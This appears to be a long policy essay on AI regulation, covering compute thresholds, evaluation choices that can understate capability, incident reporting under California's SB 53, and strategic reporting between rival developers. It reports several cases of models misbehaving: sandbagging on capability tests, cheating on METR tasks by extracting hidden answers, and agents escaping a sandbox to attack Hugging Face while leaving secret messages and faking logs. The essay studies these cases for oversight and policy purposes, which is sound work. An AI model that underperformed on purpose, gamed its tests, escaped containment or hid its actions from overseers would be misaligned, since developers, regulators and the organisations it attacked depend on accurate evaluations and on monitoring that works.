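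The timing of the laws is also evidence against avoidance. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the federal order was no longer in force and Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The EU threshold did apply, but GPT-5 was very probably well above it, so a smaller run would not have freed OpenAI from any EU obligations. A fall in compute from one model to the next is weak evidence of avoidance unless the new figure is close to a threshold that was in force when the developer planned the run.

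Publicity offers better evidence of narrow counting. Casper and colleagues cite the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The figure excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which they say the company partly distilled V3. DeepSeek was not reporting to a regulator, and the figure is a cost, but a compute total could omit the same work under any rule that doesn't count the stronger model's training.

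### Bunching among listed companies

Thresholds in American securities law have produced bunching, which researchers can measure because thousands of companies report the relevant number every year. Several rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float of $75 million or more had to comply with the internal-control rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 accounting law, years before companies with smaller floats did.

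*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significantly more companies than expected just below several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. From this excess, it estimates that the disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value. The method estimates the smooth distribution that would exist without a threshold, then measures how far companies moved to get below the threshold. The company that moved furthest gave up about as much as the rules would have cost it. In the AI example above, the equivalent would be a gap in training runs between 1 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations, from which an observer could infer that the duties cost about $60 million.

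The study makes it plausible that AI developers would avoid reporting thresholds, but offers little evidence of how common this would be. Developers can control their compute more exactly than companies can control their share price, so they can more easily stop just below a threshold. But the state AI laws mainly require documents that large developers already publish in some form, so compliance may cost much less than the $60 million assumed here. Bunching below a threshold also wouldn't show that anyone had lied, since a company just below it may really have shrunk, or may have chosen a favourable way of measuring itself.

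### Thresholds as a first filter

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as practical because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure. Citing Heim and Koessler, Casper and colleagues add that compute correlates with capability and that outsiders can verify it. A threshold also spares thousands of small companies from testing their models just to find out whether the law applies. It doesn't have to identify dangerous models exactly, provided that someone takes a closer look at the models it selects and can add any it misses.

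Critics in the industry argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve performance without adding to training compute. On this view, the law burdens large but harmless models and misses small, capable ones. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he similarly asked whether the state should assess a system's actual risks regardless of its size. But a trigger based on risk or capability would depend on tests that the developer runs itself, and the results of those tests are easier to skew than a count of operations.

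Industry pressure has sometimes made the compute threshold firmer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. One excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has also published guidelines for counting training compute, which Casper and colleagues criticise for leaving out the larger model's compute when a smaller model is distilled from it.

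The simplest remedy is to count training compute cumulatively, as the EU and the states already do for successive rounds of training. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, counting the larger model's training compute as well would close the widest remaining gap in SB 53. Developers would then have to keep records of models they never release, and regulators would have to find out that those models exist.

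Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate trigger based on cost. A developer can have a model write text, which takes a lot of computation but little money, or hire experts to write it, which is expensive but takes no computation. A developer that economised on one resource to stay under its threshold could therefore still cross the other. This works only if either trigger is enough by itself. New York's original act required a frontier model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either. A federal bill, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), also combines its tests, requiring more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditure for its "large" tier. Because these tests apply to the company, a developer could not avoid them by shrinking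 a single training run, but a company near either limit would still have a reason to stay under it.

Designation deals with avoidance most directly, because it lets the regulator cover a capable model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. In the EU, an alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt a designation, and the provider must then wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. Staying below the threshold can still delay a provider's duties, which then begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. If a model crosses 10^25, the duties begin as soon as it meets the condition, even if the provider fails to notify the Commission. California has no power to designate models, so a developer just under the threshold stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

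## Understating what a model can do

Developers infer a model's capability from tests, whereas a training run has a definite number of operations, even when people disagree about which ones to count. Developers make many choices between designing a test and publishing a description of the result, and most of these choices can lower the reported capability without making the report false.

### How an evaluation becomes a published claim

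*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities. The developer works out how the model could cause harm, designs simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some precaution, such as delaying the release. If it fails, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability.

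OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a High or Critical level of capability, and models at the Critical level require stronger safeguards.

The choice of tests can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a coding model's results on Cyber Range, a test in which a model attacks an imitation computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 7. But when the security firm Irregular ran its own challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better in two of three categories. It averaged 100 percent to the newer model's 86 on simulated network attacks, and 80 to 72 on finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular ran the two models with different software,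 which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI published both sets of results, but a developer that wanted to play down the newer model could have published only Irregular's.

Irregular also worked to draw out GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities, giving it up to 1,000 turns per challenge and making it continue when it gave up or asked for hints. An evaluator who ended each attempt at that point could have reported a lower score for the same model on the same challenges.

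Scoring rules also affect how capable a model appears. On Cyber Range, OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each scenario and counts a single success as a pass. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, it averages single attempts to measure consistency. OpenAI had kept the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. If CVE-Bench decided the classification, those three successes separated a model below High from the first one that OpenAI treated as High. However, GPT-5.3-Codex also did much better on Cyber Range.

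Developers also choose which version of a model to test. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the released version may score lower on tests of dangerous capabilities than a version without that training. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators the version without safety training and letting them train it further, so that they have better tools than the public has.

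Evaluators who test a version of a model that refuses some questions must decide how to score the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with a danger threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, but its score rises to 90 percent if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher score. The raw score would have put Astra below the threshold.

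The result also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. On a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41 percent, or 45 percent with refusals counted as successes. Both scores are below OpenAI's threshold of 54 percent, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The median expert scored 42 percent, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had used that score as the threshold, Astra would have reached it only with refusals counted as successes. For three newer tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI set provisional thresholds using a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. Banks that calculate their own risk with in-house models have similar freedom.

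Developers can also describe the same results in very different ways. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but also that it could not rule this out. Publishing only the first statement would have given readers a much lower estimate of the model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) instead compared two of its own models, concluding that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Such a conclusion is only as reliable as the assessment of the earlier model.

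### Why a low score is weak evidence

A success shows that a model can do a task, but when a model fails, the evaluators may just not have found a way to make it succeed. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 2 percent of attempts. If evaluators try 16 times, as OpenAI does on Cyber Range, they have about a 72 percent chance (0.98^16) of seeing no successes. A criminal who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

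More attempts would reduce this problem, but a model may also cause the harm by a route that the test does not cover. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to do the harmful one. In one Cyber Range scenario, OpenAI expected GPT-5.3-Codex to obtain a password by exploiting a flaw in a server's encryption, but the model found the password in data that a logging service was sending over the network. The model found the intended flaw only after OpenAI closed that route.

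OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify stronger claims about misuse, because they can give themselves better tools than human attackers have. They see no clear way to justify such claims about a model acting on its own, because evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do.

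A score may also be low because the model underperforms of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain doing so. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A developer that reports such a score in good faith has made an honest mistake. But a developer that has evidence of sandbagging, or could readily get some, understates the model's capability if it publishes the score without a warning.

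### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50 percent time horizon (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

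METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

How METR counts cheating can greatly affect a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is below 20 hours. If METR counts it as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is above 20 hours. If METR discards the four attempts, the rate is three out of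 six, or 50 percent, and the time horizon is exactly 20 hours.

The table shows METR's estimates and what each would mean under a hypothetical law requiring a report once a model's time horizon passed 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Report due, going by the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
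| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

A developer could follow METR's standard method, publish the 11.3-hour figure and conclude that it did not have to file a report. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that figure roughly level with the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

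Whether the developer had to report would also depend on the burden of proof. The intervals from the first two methods both include 24 hours. If the developer had to report unless it could show that the horizon was below 24 hours, it would owe a report under either method. If it had to report only when the evidence showed that the horizon was above 24 hours, it would not owe one under either method. With these data, the burden of proof matters more than the choice between counting cheating as failure and discarding it.

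Counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do the work it is given. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and being able to extract hidden files is relevant to cybersecurity. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR published all three figures, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review, but a developer that ran the same test in-house could have published only the lowest.

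### Disputes over OpenAI's framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer may be able to avoid a safeguard by reading its framework narrowly, whatever its model scores. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at the High level in cybersecurity, to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

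OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in stand-in tests and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

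OpenAI's reading made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluation of this ability. In its 2025 update to the framework, OpenAI had listed it among the abilities for which it was still developing tests. The card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the centre's specialists took part in the testing, so this does not show that the model could have worked alone for that long.

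The allegation remains unproven. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. SB 53's good-faith exception might not settle the matter, because on a plain reading it protects statements, while the main allegation concerns missing safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, which allowed critics to challenge it.

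Another dispute began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

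OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, confirmed that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. OpenAI later called Astra, which had no part in the attack, the first model it had designated as Critical. This implies that it had not rated the unreleased model Critical either.

The framework leaves room for disagreement about when a model reaches Critical. One way is to produce working exploits "of all severity levels" for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he acknowledged that the exploits used against Hugging Face might not meet the severity condition. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal. The attack seems to fit that description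 better, but OpenAI decides which strategies are new and which targets are hardened. Neither dispute has produced public evidence that OpenAI knew a model had crossed a threshold and reported otherwise.

### Why developers admit to dangerous capabilities

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on evidence that it called inconclusive, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of understatement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, went further and designated Astra as Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Anthropic has also acknowledged a dangerous capability, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model has probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical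 and biological weapons.

OpenAI's admissions led to delays and greater use of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed the full access that would let customers automate GPT-5.3-Codex at scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and estimated that new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The Hugging Face attack also prompted these measures, so Astra's rating was only part of the reason for them.

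However, OpenAI had less to lose than before by admitting to a High rating. Until April 2025, its policy was not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. OpenAI had also been planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, so it had already done some of the work that rating required. Even with Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

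A high rating can also help sell a model. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art performance in several fields, including cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*. A Critical rating makes that claim more believable to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems.

An understatement would also have been hard to hide. American and British government testers had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI had promised to let government agencies test Astra. Astra had also found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers of the affected software. Suppose, with invented figures, that advance preparation and extra sales cut the net cost of admitting a capability from $60 million to $10 million, and that outside testing raises the chance of detecting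 a lie from 20 to 50 percent. The penalty needed to deter lying then falls from $300 million to $20 million. Losing customers' trust could easily cost a large developer more than that, even without a fine.

These reasons apply less well to biological weapons, where a dangerous capability is harder to advertise and may be harder for outsiders to check. The biology ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore better evidence of candour than the cyber ratings. But OpenAI already had biology safeguards from earlier models, so repeating the rating for a new one added little burden. Anthropic had revised its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on whether a model crosses a particular threshold, according to *Section 2*, which probably made it easier to admit that a model had crossed CB-1.

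## Leaving incidents out of reports

In an incident, a model does something its developer neither asked for nor expected, sometimes to systems that belong to someone else. A report of the incident is evidence of capability because it shows what the model did outside the conditions the developer sets for evaluations. A developer can therefore understate the model's capabilities by leaving the incident out, without changing any evaluation scores.

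OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, inferring that it might hold the answers to the test.

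How much this reveals about the models depends on the details. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the legal think tank LawAI, repeats the researcher Stephen Casper's questions about how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, and how far the models differed from those on sale. An escape from a badly built sandbox is weaker evidence of skill. The state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so a developer can file a report without answering these questions.

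### When OpenAI discovered the attack

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and several dates could count as the date of discovery. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives the dates of the attack from Hugging Face's records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the steps by which OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

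| Date in 2026 | Event | End of the 15 days, if this was discovery |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity | 15 June at the latest |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | Not applicable |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Not applicable |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Not applicable |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts it | 31 July |
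| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own package service and starts revoking credentials | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents caused the Hugging Face breach | 4 August |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, so the choice between the last three dates would have made little difference. But if the activity in May was the start of a reportable incident, the deadline passed more than three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Irregular activity is not always an incident, and it is unclear what OpenAI's staff understood at the time. Still, a deadline that runs from discovery gives developers a reason to investigate slowly. The "reasonable belief" trigger in New York and Illinois makes it harder to gain time by delaying a conclusion.

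The reporting deadline does not start until someone notices the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own research. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company could therefore have noticed the attack sooner if it had used those guardrails in this research.

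Outside investigators did not settle what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack, but only over a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period ran from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Neither account includes May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

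### Whether the attack met the definition

Arnold and Llerena treat California, New York and Illinois as sharing a four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, so the question for New York and Illinois is how their laws would treat a similar attack in future.

Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. That leaves the fourth category, a model deceiving its developer. The deception must both happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

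In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might just have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The case for deception strengthened in August, when, according to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to bring out an attack on a real company. The exclusion would apply more easily to an Anthropic test that KQED also describes. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's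 Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. The exclusion less clearly covers this second step.

The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with so little damage far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. One could reply that about 700 agents breaking into a defended company together makes such a loss noticeably more likely, but the laws don't specify how large an increase is "material".

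California's emergency office took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later. A developer has to make the same judgement, often while an investigation is still under way. Arnold and Llerena object that the narrower view is circular, because the state needs the report to find out whether the incident showed deception or a higher risk.

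A definition based on harm also makes reporting depend on chance. Suppose each escape by agents has a 1 percent chance of hurting someone, and developers report only the escapes that do. After 80 escapes, there is about a 45 percent chance (0.99^80) that the state has received no reports. By the time it receives one, the injury has usually made the danger obvious. The developer also may not know how much harm was done, since the victim holds much of the evidence.

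### Incidents disclosed late

Other incidents became public only after outsiders found them. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance is a weak reason for leaving an incident out if the aim is to learn how often something happens, because each repetition is new information. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident, so OpenAI's decision not to disclose it was probably lawful. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

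On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions or goals, along with six reports. One report described a test in October 2025 in which a model failed to find the information it needed, uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite that file as a source. The public learned of this 11 months later. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

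OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party. The victim of an intrusion could therefore wait longest, although it needs to know most urgently, for example to change stolen passwords.

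State reports won't fill this gap for the public. California will begin publishing summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, but will anonymise them, as Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters. Anonymity makes filing less risky for a developer. It also removes the pressure to disclose that Grossman described in his example of the apple seller, because readers can't hold silence against a developer if they don't know which developers filed.

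### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state still has to prove the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety. OpenAI had assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, it deliberately left out or removed protections during testing, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also mentions further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information.

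The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The figure is hard to interpret without details, because the incidents could include many attacks like the one on Hugging Face or could be mostly minor events such as the uploaded file.

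OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. His description of OpenAI's cooperation conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

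The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers business conduct that other statutes make unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the case. But a claim that OpenAI should have reported the attack would be awkward, since the state's own emergency office has said no report was due. The claim about misleading assurances avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the definition of an incident.

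California is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the alleged conduct. It also wants $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each customer who relied on a misleading statement. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published later in November, mentions no further filing.

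### Why careful developers report more

The number of incidents a developer reports equals the number that occurred, times the share it noticed, times the share of those it reported. Suppose developer A has 50 incidents and notices 90 percent of them, while developer B has 200 and notices 10 percent. If both report everything they notice, A reports 45 and B reports 20, so B looks safer even though it had four times as many incidents.

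If each report costs a developer $1 million in lost business and official scrutiny, A pays $45 million. By cutting its monitoring to B's level, A would report only 5 incidents and save $40 million, plus the cost of the extra monitoring. Reporting would therefore give A a reason to monitor less, although it would still have some reason to keep monitoring, because an escape that nobody stops can do expensive damage.

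OpenAI's figure of more than 80 is therefore poor evidence that it controls its agents worse than other developers do. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not show the others had none. If OpenAI's monitoring was as poor as the state alleges, its own true total could also be higher. The figure also depends on what counts as one incident. Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, though it involved hundreds of agents and, by Dubach's count, 17,613 actions.

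Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive when a developer has to report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports so that the state doesn't punish those that look for problems. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a rule would reduce the advantage a developer gains by not looking for incidents. It would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for monitoring, as OpenAI has already begun to do.

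Regulators could also ask each developer to estimate what share of its incidents it notices. Dividing the reported number by that share gives 50 for A and 200 for B, which restores the correct order. But B could lower its estimated total from 200 to 25 by falsely claiming to notice 80 percent of its incidents. Someone else would therefore have to test the claim, for example by staging incidents and counting how many B catches.

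## Hiding or exaggerating progress to influence rivals

Rivals also read what a developer publishes. In the earlier example, the cost of their reaction was fixed at $20 million. But a rival might respond to the same report by spending more, carrying on as before or giving up. A developer that can guess how a rival will respond has a reason to adjust its report.

### A race between two developers

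Suppose two companies are racing to build the same kind of model, and one is six months ahead. The company behind can't see the leader's work, so it relies on the leader's report. It may speed up by hiring staff and buying computing power if it thinks the race is close, or switch to another product if it thinks the leader is out of reach. Otherwise it carries on at the same pace.

Let a be the amount the leader loses if the laggard speeds up, and b the amount it gains if the laggard gives up. Replacing a true report with a false one changes the chance that the laggard speeds up by Δs and the chance that it gives up by Δq. The false report pays when

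bΔq − aΔs > pF,

where pF is the expected penalty, as before. The cost of legal duties and the reaction of investors would also belong on the left, but this example leaves them out.

Hiding a lead usually makes the laggard less likely to speed up and less likely to quit. This helps the leader when the laggard has plenty of money, because the laggard would probably have sped up and was never going to quit. Exaggerating a lead usually makes both reactions more likely, which helps the leader when the laggard is short of money and close to quitting.

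The same inequality applies to the laggard's reports, with a as its loss when the leader speeds up and b as its gain when the leader eases off. Understating its progress helps the laggard on both terms, because a leader that feels safe is less likely to speed up and more likely to ease off. Exaggerating is riskier, since a leader that thinks its rival is close has good reason to speed up. Exaggeration helps only if it persuades the leader to put its effort elsewhere.

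The figures below are invented. For the leader, a is $100 million and b is $300 million. For the laggard, a is $50 million and b is $100 million.

| False report | Rival | Chance that the rival speeds up | Chance that the rival gives up or eases off | Result before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader hides its lead | Well-funded laggard | 60% → 20% | 0% → 0% | Gains $40 million |
| Leader exaggerates its lead | Well-funded laggard | 60% → 80% | 0% → 0% | Loses $20 million |
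| Leader hides its lead | Laggard short of money | 30% → 10% | 10% → 0% | Loses $10 million |
| Leader exaggerates its lead | Laggard short of money | 30% → 40% | 10% → 30% | Gains $50 million |
| Laggard hides its progress | Any leader | 40% → 10% | 20% → 50% | Gains $45 million |
| Laggard claims to be ahead | Leader with no other business | 40% → 90% | 20% → 5% | Loses $40 million |
| Laggard claims to be ahead | Leader with other products | 40% → 50% | 20% → 40% | Gains $15 million |

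For example, when the leader exaggerates its progress to a laggard that is short of money, the leader gains 300 × 0.2 = $60 million because the laggard is more likely to quit. It also loses 100 × 0.1 = $10 million because the laggard is more likely to speed up, which leaves a net gain of $50 million. When the laggard hides its progress, it gains 100 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.3 = $45 million. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter the leader and $225 million to deter the laggard.

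These figures assume that the rival believes the report. If the laggard knows that leaders tend to exaggerate and reacts half as strongly, the leader's gain falls from $50 million to $25 million. Heavy penalties for false reports make lying more expensive, but they also make reports more believable, so a developer that lies anyway has more influence on its rivals.

### Ignorance, silence and delay

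Economists and political scientists have modelled similar races. In the five models below, firms or states may lack information, stay silent or learn things late, but they cannot make false reports.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

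If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so the leader can't be any safer than this without tempting its rival to overtake. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 0.9, it is 10 percent.

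Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information generally makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two races, each between two teams, with capabilities spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster: enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Chance of disaster: enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
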